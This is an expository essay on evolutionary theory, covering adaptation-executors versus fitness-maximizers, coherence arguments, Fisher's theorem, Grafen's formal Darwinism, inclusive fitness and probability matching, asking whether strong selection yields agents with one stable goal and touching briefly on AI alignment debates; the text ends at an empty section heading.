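# Adaptation-Executors and Fitness-Maximizers: What Natural Selection Shows About Whether Strong Selection Produces Clear-Cut Agents

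## What the distinction says, and what crisp agency would be

Evolutionary psychology studies the mind as a product of natural selection. In this field, an adaptation-executor is an organism whose behaviour comes from mechanisms that past selection built, whether or not they help it reproduce now. A fitness-maximizer would be an organism that represents its own reproductive success as a goal and chooses whatever most increases it. Evolutionary psychologists hold that organisms, including people, are adaptation-executors.

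The distinction between adaptation-executors and fitness-maximizers began as advice to psychologists on how to ask evolutionary questions, and has since become evidence in an argument about agency. Selection has acted on living things for three to four billion years, always favoring reproduction, and it has produced animals with many drives that often conflict. Some writers conclude that selection, however strong, does not produce creatures with one clear goal. Others reply that evolution was a weak, indirect form of selection and that a stronger form would produce such creatures. Writers on artificial intelligence have pursued the question most, because developers also shape AI systems by keeping whatever scores well.

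### Selection, fitness and adaptation

Natural selection requires things that reproduce, offspring that resemble their parents, and occasional random changes (mutations) in what parents pass on. Most mutations do damage, but a few make their bearers reproduce more, and those tend to spread. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe this process as feedback, in which a design that causes more copies of itself becomes more common until it replaces its rivals, and a design that causes fewer disappears. Luck can also spread a useless mutation through a whole population, but only retained improvements accumulate over generations into something as intricate as an eye.

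Fitness is the average number of surviving offspring that a heritable design produces, compared with its rivals. If lightning kills the best-designed gazelle in a herd before it breeds, its design is no less fit, because fitness is an average.

A design can also spread through relatives, who are likelier than strangers to carry it. Inclusive fitness takes account of this: it is an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who introduced the idea in 1964, gave the weights as one for a clone, a half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling and an eighth for a cousin. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, write the quantity as

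W = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz

Here w̄ is average reproductive success in the population, and Δz is how far the organism's behaviour departs from the average. β₀ is the rate at which that departure changes the organism's own number of offspring, β₁ is the rate at which it changes a social partner's, and r is their relatedness. For an act of altruism β₀ is a cost (−c) and β₁ a benefit (b), so selection favours the act when rb is greater than c. For example, selection favours a bird giving up one chick of her own to help a full sister raise three extra, since r is ½ and half of three is more than one. Each chick counts only once. If a third bird later helps the helper, the chicks saved are credited to the third bird, and a biologist who also credits them to the helper will overestimate the advantage of helping.

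Wild and West call the idea that selection leads organisms to look as if they were designed to maximize this quantity an "incredibly useful approximation". An as-if maximizer is an organism that behaves the way a maximizer of some quantity would, whatever goes on inside it.

An adaptation is a feature that spread because it aided reproduction in past environments. Milk is an adaptation because mammals that fed their young left more offspring. The oxygen that plants give off is not, because it is a waste product of photosynthesis and no plant spread by letting animals breathe. Tooby and Cosmides add that wild horses don't have saddle-shaped humps or luggage racks, because selection builds only what serves the reproduction of the organism and its kin. Since the definition depends on a feature's past effects, a feature can remain an adaptation long after it has stopped helping its bearers.

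### Susan's eggs and the ice cream

The distinction gets its name from a sentence in the same chapter: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Tooby and Cosmides reason that selection acted on past generations and built mechanisms, which now produce behaviour in response to current surroundings. Selection does not then adjust the particular acts of particular animals.

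In their example, a woman called Susan is salting her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximizers will ask how this increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask which salt-preference mechanism, if any, produces the behaviour, and how that mechanism suited the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages in which most of human evolution took place. The mechanism would explain why Susan salts her eggs even if the salt does her no good.

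They wrote that some mechanisms probably work by seeking a goal, but a goal like staying warm or protecting an infant. They doubted that any computational system could hold "maximize your fitness" as a goal. Their approach set them against researchers who look for adaptation by counting the children people have today.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, based a short essay on their sentence. The essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, is on the website Read the Sequences. He writes that fifty thousand years ago, human taste buds steered people toward sugar and fat, which were scarce and badly needed. The taste buds have not changed since, but a scoop of ice cream now holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the environment that shaped them, and people enjoy eating it to the detriment of their health. Yudkowsky overstates his case when he claims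 that nobody deliberately trying to maximize inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless starving, since such a person might eat one to please a host, but his general point holds.

The essay also compares taste buds to a Phillips-head screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. The screwdriver's purpose was only in its designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer, and exist because a long line of ancestors who liked sugar ate apples and had children. Today the same taste buds may lead someone to eat chocolate, become overweight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, which is the reverse of the effect that produced them. Yudkowsky thinks overeating is too recent a problem for selection to have done much about it.

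### Matching the criterion and being crisp

Crisp agency means having one stable goal, of whatever content, that explains choices consistently across situations, including new ones. Because the goal can have any content, whether an organism has one clear goal is a separate question from whether its goal matches the selection criterion, the quantity by which the selection process keeps or discards variants. Discussions of evolution often confuse the two questions. A person who loves ice cream, for example, is not a fitness-maximizer, but their choices are not necessarily muddled.

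A creature that wanted only sweetness would trade sleep, safety and mates for it at fixed rates and plan years ahead to get more, in every environment it entered. It might well flourish in an orchard, but in a city with ice cream it would die early and childless. Its goal would not match fitness, yet it would be as crisp as any agent could be. An insect might instead have dozens of reflexes, each of which raised its ancestors' fitness in one kind of forest. In that forest it may behave exactly as a fitness-maximizer would, but on a lit street its reflexes may fire in combinations that no single goal explains.

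So ice cream, contraception and other cases of people acting against their own fitness show that human behavior doesn't always match what selection favored, but they leave open whether people are crisp agents.

A mind with many separate mechanisms may or may not make consistent choices. Tooby and Cosmides argue that evolution has no special tendency toward simple and general principles of operation, since selection keeps any modification that helps, however untidy, and a lineage must keep working while it changes. They therefore expect psychologists to find a great many separate mechanisms. But the eye, their favourite example, also has many specialized parts, and together those parts do one job very well.

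The philosopher Samir Okasha holds that biologists can usefully treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", and that purpose, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is enhancing fitness. Unity of purpose is easy to confuse with crispness, but it concerns what an organism's traits are for. Every trait of a creature could have spread because it contributed to fitness, and the creature could still make choices in a supermarket that fit no stable goal.

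### Why strong optimization might make agents crisp

The main reason to expect crisp agency comes from what philosophers and economists call coherence arguments. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an example. Someone in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to the preferred city each time. After three rides they are back in Berkeley with $150 less, so by their own preferences they would have done better to stay there.

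People do make choices that fit no consistent set of values, though usually less absurd ones. In the entry's simplified version of the Allais paradox, most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also choose a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has value zero and u is the value of a prize, the first choice requires that u($1 million) be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). Dividing both sides by ten shows that the 10% chance of $1 million must then be worth more than the 9% chance of $5 million, so no assignment of values allows both choices. A bookmaker can charge such a person a penny to switch gambles, and later another penny to switch back.

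Behaviour of this kind wastes resources, so the argument is that strong and general enough optimization should remove it. The entry lists a fitness criterion among the pressures that would remove it, but also gives three limits. A bounded agent, one with limited knowledge, computation, memory or lifetime, cannot be perfectly coherent. An inconsistency that does its owner no harm may last forever. And the pressure removes an inconsistency only where some alternative exists that takes a reasonable amount of computation. An animal would need, among other things, the brain tissue to run that alternative.

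Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways coherence could arise in actual creatures. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and reform them. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour more coherent versions. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace was answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had pointed out that any behaviour at all maximizes something. Even a creature that lies twitching on the ground is a perfect maximizer if its goal is to make exactly those twitches. Grace agrees, but replies that coherence depends on a creature's internal state as well as its behaviour. She compares two parked cars that look alike from outside. The couple in one car are enjoying each other's company, while the couple in the other cannot agree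 whether to drive to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off sooner or later. A creature with conflicting preferences is likewise under some pressure to change, and Grace guesses that it will usually end up wanting much the same things as before, with less waste.

Grace's argument is weakest on evolution. She works out only the route by which an agent reforms itself, and says she expects the others to be similar but has not thought them through. Natural selection has to work through the other two routes, because an organism such as a mosquito does not examine its preferences. For organisms these two routes are nearly the same, since selection shapes them through competition between variants. Grace also concedes that the force toward coherence was evidently too weak to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and adds that its strength depends on how difficult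 reform is and on the machinery available for it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only a "non-zero pressure" toward coherence, and only for systems that are already somewhat goal-directed.

People who expect AI to be a crisp agent add the premise that powerful agents will be highly optimized. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński give two reasons for this, either of which would be sufficient. The practical ways of building a very capable agent tend to involve strong and general optimization, and a very capable agent would go on to optimize itself. They describe one exception, a system that developers make powerful by applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms and then somehow prevent from modifying itself or building other agents. If they are right, the lack of crisp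 agency in animals is a poor guide to highly optimized agents.

The pseudonymous writer DragonGod takes the opposite view in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023). A system is strongly coherent in this sense if its decisions approximate choosing the action with the highest expected value under a single fixed utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. DragonGod argues that no animal fits that description. Humans and other mammals feel fear, play, make friends and love their young. Each of these served their ancestors' fitness, yet mammals value them for their own sake. DragonGod counts this as strong evidence that selection produces "contextual influences on decision making", but labels the whole post low-confidence speculation.

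The evidence bears mostly on whether animals' goals match the selection criterion, rather than on whether animals are crisp agents. Mammals value friendship for itself, which shows that their goals do not match the criterion, but an animal that valued only sweetness would show the same mismatch. An agent with several values can still be crisp, because one utility function can contain food, safety and company, provided the rates at which the agent trades them off stay fixed. Evidence against crispness would have to show that these rates shift with the context. On this point, DragonGod asserts, without giving data, that fixed goals predict animals' behaviour badly. One commenter answered that most animals are adapted to their local surroundings, and that people might have become coherent after another million years or two in an industrial society. Another thought that agents will tend to settle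 only the conflicts they care about, since turning themselves into maximizers of one function would go against their existing preferences.

### Two explanations and their predictions

Suppose that animals are not crisp agents. The structural explanation is that selection leaves agency messy however strong it becomes. The best argument for this comes from Tooby and Cosmides, though they were not writing about this dispute. If selection keeps any modification that helps, more selection means more modifications, and nothing in the process favours organising them around one goal. The limited-selection explanation is that agency stayed messy only because evolution's selection was too weak, noisy or indirect. The argument for this is the one the taxi example illustrates: inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a strict enough selection process will eventually remove them.

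Selection can become stronger, so that poor choosers leave far fewer descendants than good ones; more frequent, with more rounds of keeping and discarding; or more direct, acting on choices themselves, whereas evolution acts on genes that help build the brain that makes them. On the limited-selection view, each change should reduce inconsistency, starting with the most harmful inconsistencies. The improvement should extend to situations the lineage has never met, because a single goal applies there too. On the structural view, these changes should produce more and better-tuned mechanisms, but unfamiliar situations should still expose inconsistencies between them.

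Both views predict that a lineage under harder selection will get better at whatever selection rewards, so breeding animals for a task and finding that they improve at it does not distinguish the views. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to vary the selection and then test the animals in a different setting from the one they were selected in.

Both views are also easy to defend against contrary evidence. Defenders of the limited-selection view can say of any inconsistent creature that selection had not yet gone far enough, while defenders of the structural view can say that any consistent creature is a patchwork that nobody has yet tested in the right place. To make the limited-selection view testable, its defenders have to predict how fast inconsistency falls as selection continues, or at least that it falls. Defenders of the structural view have to predict the point at which it stops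 falling.

### Executing instructions and maximizing a score

A third possibility is that the disagreement is partly about words. A chess program only executes instructions, but it also looks for the move that leads to the highest-scoring position. Both descriptions are true, because the first is about how the program works and the second is about what it achieves. Similarly, an organism may maximize expected fitness by executing adaptations, and fail only when its environment differs from the one its ancestors lived in.

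Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, accept that a biologist can explain a system either by its steps or by an apparent goal. The explanation by goal is shorter, takes less computing, and suggests hypotheses about how the system works, but it can leave out details that matter. A system can also have more than one correct goal. They note that a cheetah's goal is equally to catch prey and to produce offspring, over very different timescales.

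This shows that executing adaptations and maximizing something are compatible, but it gives less support to the claim that animals maximize fitness in particular. A chess program computes its score and uses it to compare moves, whereas nobody has found an animal that computes its inclusive fitness. And if a theorist can always attribute a fitness-reducing act to mistaken "expectations", with no evidence of those expectations apart from the act, then the account fits whatever the animal does, as it would fit the creature twitching on the ground.

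Describing something in terms of a goal is useful only if the description predicts its behaviour in new conditions. Suppose the rules of chess change so that the player who loses every piece wins. A program whose score counts pieces will keep trying to hold on to them, and will lose. Its score no longer matches the criterion for winning, but "it maximizes that score" still predicts its moves and is far shorter than a list of its instructions. Only experiments can show whether such a short description would predict the behaviour of an animal taken out of the conditions that shaped its ancestors.

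## Whether selection theory predicts organisms that maximize fitness

Ecologists who study animal behaviour usually assume that natural selection makes organisms maximize fitness within the limits of their bodies and surroundings. They work out which clutch size or foraging route would produce the most descendants, then check whether the animals come close to it. Population geneticists, who use mathematics to study how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that this assumption is justified. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, argues that the disagreement should worry both groups. If the geneticists are right, ecologists have built whole research programmes on an unjustified and perhaps false assumption. But if selection does not push populations towards higher fitness, geneticists will find it harder to explain why living things are so well adapted.

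The assumption that selection maximizes fitness can also mean different things. It can be about the average fitness of a population, as the most famous theorem in the field is, or about the fitness of each organism, which is what matters for the question of agency. It can also be about where evolution stops or about the direction it moves until then. A population might move steadily towards higher average fitness and still stop well short of the maximum.

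### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It connects the rise in average fitness to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely organisms differ, and the additive part of it comes from the separate effects of genes, which offspring inherit reliably. For a population with distinct generations, the theorem is

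Δ′w̄ = V / w̄

where w̄ is average fitness, V is the additive genetic variance in fitness, and Δ′w̄ is a change in average fitness from one generation to the next.

A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to show that selection never lowers average fitness. Early readers took it that way, including Sewall Wright, who pictured populations climbing the hills of a landscape whose height is average fitness. Fisher rejected this reading and constructed a case in which average fitness falls. In 1972 George Price proposed a reading on which the theorem is exactly true. On his reading, Δ′w̄ is only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if every gene kept the average effect on fitness it had at the start of the generation.

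This leaves out a lot, as a simple game shows. In a large population of asexual animals, each animal meets one partner at random. An animal has two offspring if neither it nor its partner helps. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by one and increases its partner's by three.

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's offspring | 4 | 1 |
| Non-helper's offspring | 5 | 2 |

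An animal has one more offspring if it does not help, whoever its partner is. When 90% of the animals are helpers, helpers average 3.7 offspring and non-helpers 4.7, for an overall average of 3.8. In the next generation only 87.6% are helpers, and the average falls to 3.75. The decline continues until no helpers are left and every animal has two offspring, half as many as when they all helped.

Fisher's theorem holds exactly in every generation of this decline. The two types differ by one offspring, so the variance in fitness at the start is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing this by the average fitness, 3.8, gives a rise of 0.024. Average fitness would rise by that much if non-helpers replaced some helpers and every animal still received as much help as before. But each animal is now slightly less likely to meet a helper, which reduces its offspring by 0.071 on average, so average fitness falls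 by 0.047.

Okasha, following Price, suggests preserving the theorem's biological meaning by reading Δ′w̄ as the effect of selection in a constant environment. The loss of help would then count as a change in the environment. Birch replies that selection caused that loss. In a game like this one, selection cannot act without changing the environment, so this reading describes a situation that never occurs.

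Average fitness rises reliably in models with a single genetic locus (a position on the chromosome), random mating, selection only on survival, and fitness that does not depend on what others in the population are like. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran constructed a two-locus model in which average fitness falls and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Average fitness can fall in such models because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that helps a parent may harm offspring who inherit it in a different combination. Selection is usually even less likely to maximize fitness when fitness depends on how common each type is, and some populations settle at a minimum of fitness. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that selection of this kind maximizes even some other quantity closely related to fitness.

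### The organism as a maximizing agent

In the helping game average fitness falls, but each animal ends up doing the best it can given what the others do, a state game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A lone helper among non-helpers would have one offspring instead of two. Individuals can therefore maximize their own fitness in this sense even when selection does not maximize the average.

Behavioural ecologists rely on this idea about individuals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of biologists who say that female rats kill their malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. The biologists need not believe that rats reason this way. They treat the rat as if it were maximizing fitness, and the mathematical question is whether selection justifies this.

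The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove that selection theory predicts organisms that maximize fitness. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) describes the core of Darwin's theory as the claim that a mechanical process can produce the appearance of design. Population genetics now describes the process mathematically, and the mathematics of optimization, in which an agent picks the best of its options, can describe the appearance of design. Grafen thought biology lacked a general proof connecting population genetics to optimization.

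Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, set out to provide one. The Price equation, named after the same George Price, describes how the average of some inherited score changes between generations. The score might be the number of copies of a gene that an organism carries. In its simpler form the equation is

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄

where p is the score, w is the number of offspring, and Cov(w, p) measures how far organisms with high scores also have many offspring. An optimization program consists of a set of possible phenotypes (an organism's observable traits and behaviour) and a quantity to maximize. Its solution is the phenotype with the highest value.

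Grafen proved four links between natural selection and fitness maximization. If every organism has the best possible phenotype, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no possible alternative would spread if it appeared. If all organisms fall short equally, there are again no fitness differences, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared. If organisms differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness. Finally, if there are no fitness differences and no possible alternative would spread, every organism has the best possible phenotype.

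In these proofs, Grafen assumes that there is no mutation, that genes have a fair chance of getting into eggs and sperm, and that all the organisms face the same problem. The 2002 version also excludes social interactions and cases where an organism's fitness depends on what others do. In 2006 he extended the links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity that organisms maximize. Later work suggested treating the make-up of the population as part of each organism's environment. Under this approach, a phenotype that is best in one generation may not be best in the next.

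Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they support a general principle of maximization. His main example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are resistant to malaria, people with two copies have the disease, and people with none have neither the resistance nor the disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, for every ten children that a person with one copy has on average, a person with no copy has eight and a person with two copies has two. The standard model then settles at 64% of people having no copy, 32% having one and 4% having two. The gene's frequency then stops changing, although only about a third of people have the fittest phenotype.

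A population can also be optimal without staying that way. Suppose that everyone has one copy, and so has the best phenotype. Each parent passes on one of its two versions at random, so only half of the children will have one copy, while a quarter will have none and a quarter will have two. Ecologists need a link between optimal behaviour and the points where evolution comes to rest, and the four links do not provide it.

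Grafen's links also provide no reason to expect populations to approach an optimum. In the evolutionary version of rock-paper-scissors, each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the third. Rock spreads until paper can invade, paper spreads until scissors can invade, and then rock returns. At every step the gene associated with higher fitness spreads, as the Price equation requires, but the organisms do not improve overall. Grafen has drawn attention to cases like sickle-cell anaemia and conceded that they may call the meaning of his links into question. He still sees "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", which Birch thinks goes too far.

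The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein made a more promising argument, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. The population may stop temporarily several times because of genetic details, as the sickle-cell population does, but a new mutation can start it moving again. For example, a gene that protected against malaria in one copy or two, and never caused disease, would spread and remove the problem. Hammerstein argued that the last stop is a Nash equilibrium, where every organism does the best it can given what the others do. The argument works only if mutations can overcome the genetic obstacles and the environment stays the same long enough for them to do so. Birch points out that theory cannot establish either condition, since both depend on what happened to a particular species.

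He concludes that biologists should stop looking for one principle that covers all of evolution and ask under what conditions selection leads to the best phenotype. When an animal's trait turns out to be close to the best, they can infer that something like those conditions held among its ancestors. Okasha reaches much the same view in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, according to Wilson's review. He thinks that biologists who explain traits as adaptations have to justify doing so with evidence about organisms, because no theorem can justify it.

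### Relatives and neighbours

The helping game ends so badly because partners meet at random. If partners tend to be relatives, much of the help goes to other helpers. A helper has one fewer offspring and its partner has three more, so by Hamilton's rule (rb > c) helping spreads when relatedness is greater than a third. Full siblings would all end up helping, and would behave as if they maximized inclusive fitness.

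Hamilton assumed that selection is weak, meaning that the competing types differ only slightly in fitness, when he proved that selection increases inclusive fitness. Biologists who use his rule usually also assume that the effects of different social acts add up, but this may be false. For example, if two hunters together catch more than twice as much as one hunter alone, the extra food depends on both of them, and it is unclear how much to credit to each. Knowing the costs, the benefits and the relatedness is then not enough to predict whether a gene for joint hunting will spread, because that also depends on how common the gene already is.

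Economists and biologists have asked whether organisms generally seem to pursue some other goal. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) studied a population divided into small groups, or patches, whose members affect one another's success. They asked whether individuals behave as if they were maximizing something when the population is in a state that no mutant type can invade. They found no simple goal centered on the individual that works in general, because a gene's success depends on how its many carriers, who often live side by side, fare over many generations.

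They found that such a goal exists when selection is weak. The researcher can then calculate how often neighbours share a gene by descent as if there were no selection, and summarize the effects of many generations in a few fixed numbers. Individuals behave as if they cared about a weighted sum of their own payoff, the payoff the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and how their payoff compares with their neighbours'. In an earlier working paper, Alger, Lehmann and Weibull (2015) called the concern for the group "Kantian morality", after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

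The helping game gives a rough idea of how such a goal works. Suppose that, rivalry aside, an animal gives weight k to the payoff everyone would get if they all acted as it does, and weight 1 − k to its own payoff. If it helps a partner that does not help, its own payoff is 1, and everyone would get 4 if they all helped, so the weighted total is (1 − k) + 4k, or 1 + 3k. If it does not help either, its own payoff and the payoff if everyone did the same are both 2, so the total is 2. It should therefore help if k is greater than a third, and the same is true if its partner helps. Hamilton's rule also favours helping when relatedness is greater than a third. Rivalry would make the animal less willing to help, since a helper with an unhelpful partner ends up four offspring behind that partner.

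An animal with this three-part goal could be a crisp agent, because the weights are fixed. But selection would in time favour different weights if the structure of the population changed, for example if the animals began to live in larger groups or travel further before breeding. So the goal describes how animals behave in the kind of population they evolved in, and may not describe how they would behave in another.

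### Inclusive fitness as an approximation

Many biologists do not require a general proof. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that the mathematical critics are right about the most general models, but argue that studying social behaviour would be nearly impossible without inclusive fitness.

Critics of inclusive fitness prefer to count all of an organism's offspring, including those it owes to help from others. This count predicts changes in gene frequency in a wider range of cases. Defenders of inclusive fitness object mainly that the count depends partly on the genes of the organism's partners, which the organism cannot change. It makes sense to say that an organism looks designed to maximize something only if the organism could get more of it by behaving differently. Inclusive fitness meets this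 condition because it counts the effects of the organism's own actions. It is also easy to use in the field, since a biologist who knows the family tree and can count offspring needs no information about particular genes.

This is a good argument for using inclusive fitness but a weaker one for believing that selection maximizes it. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that effects on the number of births may often be additive, whereas effects on survival are more likely to be multiplicative. They also say they have proved elsewhere that additive models fit a very wide range of situations, including some in which other theorists had failed to find maximization of inclusive fitness.

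Biologists have recently disagreed about which social effects to count in fitness. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argue that inclusive fitness leaves out the help an organism receives, and that organisms look designed to maximize "folk inclusive fitness", which includes it. They describe a species that breeds in pairs, in which one partner has two offspring if the other helps and none otherwise. The partner who decides first can either reproduce or help, and helping gives it 2r for its partner's two offspring. As Fromhage and Jennions understand inclusive fitness, reproducing adds nothing, because the offspring depend on someone else's help. The animal would then always prefer to help, which is absurd.

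Wild and West reply that this misreads Hamilton. Inclusive fitness leaves out only the unusual help or harm that an individual gets from its particular neighbours, and keeps the help that every member of the population can expect. Any animal that reproduces in this species gets a helper, so the reproducer keeps credit for its two offspring, and reproducing is better than helping unless the partners are clones. They add that folk inclusive fitness has no precise mathematical definition, and that where it has given correct answers, two errors have cancelled out. Their reply seems right about this example. The dispute matters less for agency than its tone suggests, since both parties think that organisms look designed to maximize one quantity but disagree about how to calculate it.

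Wild and West also work through a model of young animals leaving home, which shows what inclusive fitness can do and where weak selection comes in. A fraction μ of those who leave die on the way. The rest compete for places in other groups, while those who stay compete with their relatives. Leaving is therefore costly to the animal but opens up places for its kin. Let z be the fraction who leave. Selection stops changing z when

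μ = r(1 − z) / (1 − μz)

If a quarter die on the way and relatedness stays at a half, z is 4/7, so about 57% should leave. (In the full model, relatedness itself falls as more animals leave.) An observer who looked only at each animal's own chances would expect none to leave. Wild and West's formula for an individual's inclusive fitness is strictly correct only if the individual's tendency to leave differs very little from the average.

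### Conflict inside one body

All these models treat the organism as a single unit, though its genes may have different interests. Conflict among genes can cause some of the organism's traits to evolve for reasons other than its fitness, which breaks the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an agent.

In many flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) stop the plant from making pollen. Plants usually inherit their mitochondria through the seed, so mitochondrial genes in pollen are usually not passed on. If a plant that makes no pollen can put more resources into seeds, the gene that stops pollen production spreads. Genes in the cell's nucleus are passed on through both seeds and pollen, so they lose one of these routes when the plant makes no pollen. Okasha says that this male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant, though one can describe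 it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

Some genes also get into more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive. If a gene gets into 90% of them instead of the usual 50%, then while it is rare it will spread even if carriers have 40% fewer offspring. Its relative transmission is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary gene in an organism with the usual number of offspring. Selection therefore spreads a gene that lowers its carriers' fitness.

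Such conflicts may be limited. A cheating gene that lowers an organism's fertility also harms the organism's other genes, so any of those that suppress it will tend to spread. Levin and Grafen call this the "parliament of the genes", an established phrase, and think it explains why most of an organism's parts work together to benefit most of its genes.

Wilson objects that Okasha's condition is too strict if a single gene in conflict with the rest can break it, since then hardly any organism would count as an agent. His example is the red fire ant, in which workers that carry one version of a gene behead queens that have two copies of another version. The killing benefits the version the workers carry. A biologist could explain it as that gene's strategy, but it is also something the whole ant does, and Wilson sees no need to stop treating the ant as the agent. He thinks unity of purpose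 comes in degrees, as it does in people, who remain agents even though their minds are often divided.

Wilson's view seems better for most animals. A lack of unity of purpose does not by itself make an organism's choices inconsistent. A plant without pollen makes no inconsistent choices, and the fire ants kill the same kind of queen every time. Conflict among genes would make an animal a less clear-cut agent if different genes pushed its behaviour towards different ends and the balance between them changed with the circumstances. These examples show only that genes in one body can favour different outcomes.

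### When everyone faces the same risk

Risk is one of the topics on which Okasha discusses whether adaptation and rational choice diverge. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, model how they might. Each organism in the model makes one choice in its life, and its offspring inherit its way of choosing.

Suppose a whole population shares an environment that is in state A with probability 0.75 and state B with probability 0.25, independently in each generation. Each organism picks action A or action B before it knows the state. If its action matches the state, it leaves three offspring, and otherwise it leaves none. Always picking A gives an organism 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 expected offspring, more than any other way of choosing. But the first time state B occurs, all the organisms that always pick A leave no offspring, so their type goes extinct.

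Now take a large population of a type whose members each pick A with probability q. In state A, a fraction q of them leave three offspring each, so their numbers grow by a factor of 3q. In state B they grow by a factor of 3(1 − q). Over a long period, three quarters of the generations are in state A, so the average growth factor per generation is

g = 3 × q^0.75 × (1 − q)^0.25

The long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors, because those factors multiply over the generations. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives 0.75/q = 0.25/(1 − q), so the type that grows fastest picks A with probability q = 0.75. Biologists and psychologists call this probability matching.

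| Probability of picking A | Expected offspring of one organism | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 (extinct) |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 75% | 1.875 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The result depends on the risk being common to everyone. If each organism's surroundings were instead in state A or B independently of its neighbours', and a large population always picked A, three quarters of its members would succeed in every generation. That population would multiply by 2.25 per generation and soon outnumber the matchers. Brennan and Lo conclude that when individuals face risks separately, selection favours choices that are best for the individual, while shared risks can favour choices that look irrational.

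They explain aversion to risk in a similar way. A type whose members all have three offspring in every generation grows faster than a type whose members all have two in half of the generations and four in the other half. Over one generation of each kind, the first type multiplies by nine and the second by eight.

Exact matching also depends on how bad a mistake is. If an organism whose action does not fit the state leaves one offspring instead of none, the same calculation gives a best q of 1, so always picking A does best. If a mistake leaves half an offspring on average, the best q is 0.85. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao 2026) applies the model to populations of copied AI agents, and its matching result likewise requires all-or-nothing success. It also requires a reward state that all the copies share and exact shares of the population taking each action.

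Brennan and Lo suggest that the behaviours they derive are nearly universal among living things, which seems too strong. Bad weather may destroy every unprepared nest in a valley, but many choices, such as which bush to search for berries, carry risks that each animal faces mostly alone. For those choices, their own model predicts that animals will take the option with the higher expected return.

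### Grafen's reply about relative fitness

Grafen had already argued that organisms facing shared risks are maximizers too, if we measure reproductive success relative to everyone else's. If population size stays constant, one offspring makes up a tenth of the next generation in a population of ten, while a thousand offspring make up only a thousandth in a population of a million. So an offspring counts for more when others have few.

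In the example above, when 75% of organisms pick A, the population averages 2.25 offspring in state A and 0.75 in state B. An organism that picks A has three offspring in state A, which is 1.33 times the average. Since state A occurs three quarters of the time, its expected relative fitness is 0.75 × 1.33 = 1. An organism that picks B does four times as well as the average in state B, which occurs a quarter of the time, so its expected relative fitness is also 1. Neither choice has an advantage, so selection does not tend to change the proportions.

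If instead 90% pick A, an organism that picks A has an expected relative fitness of 0.83 and one that picks B has 2.5, so organisms that pick B will become more common. Grafen concludes that each organism at equilibrium maximizes its expected relative fitness. This removes the need for the usual explanation, bet-hedging, in which organisms accept fewer offspring on average to avoid the risk of having very few.

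The reply works, but it supports less than the phrase "maximizing agent" suggests. In a population where 75% pick A, both actions have the same expected relative fitness, so an organism that always picks A, one that always picks B and one that picks at random are all maximizing it. Expected relative fitness explains the proportions in the population but doesn't predict what any one organism will do. The calculation also assumes that if mutation can produce two ways of behaving, it can produce any random mixture of them. Grafen calls this the convexity assumption. He admits that it is untrue but thinks it a reasonable simplification.

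### Results at different strengths of selection

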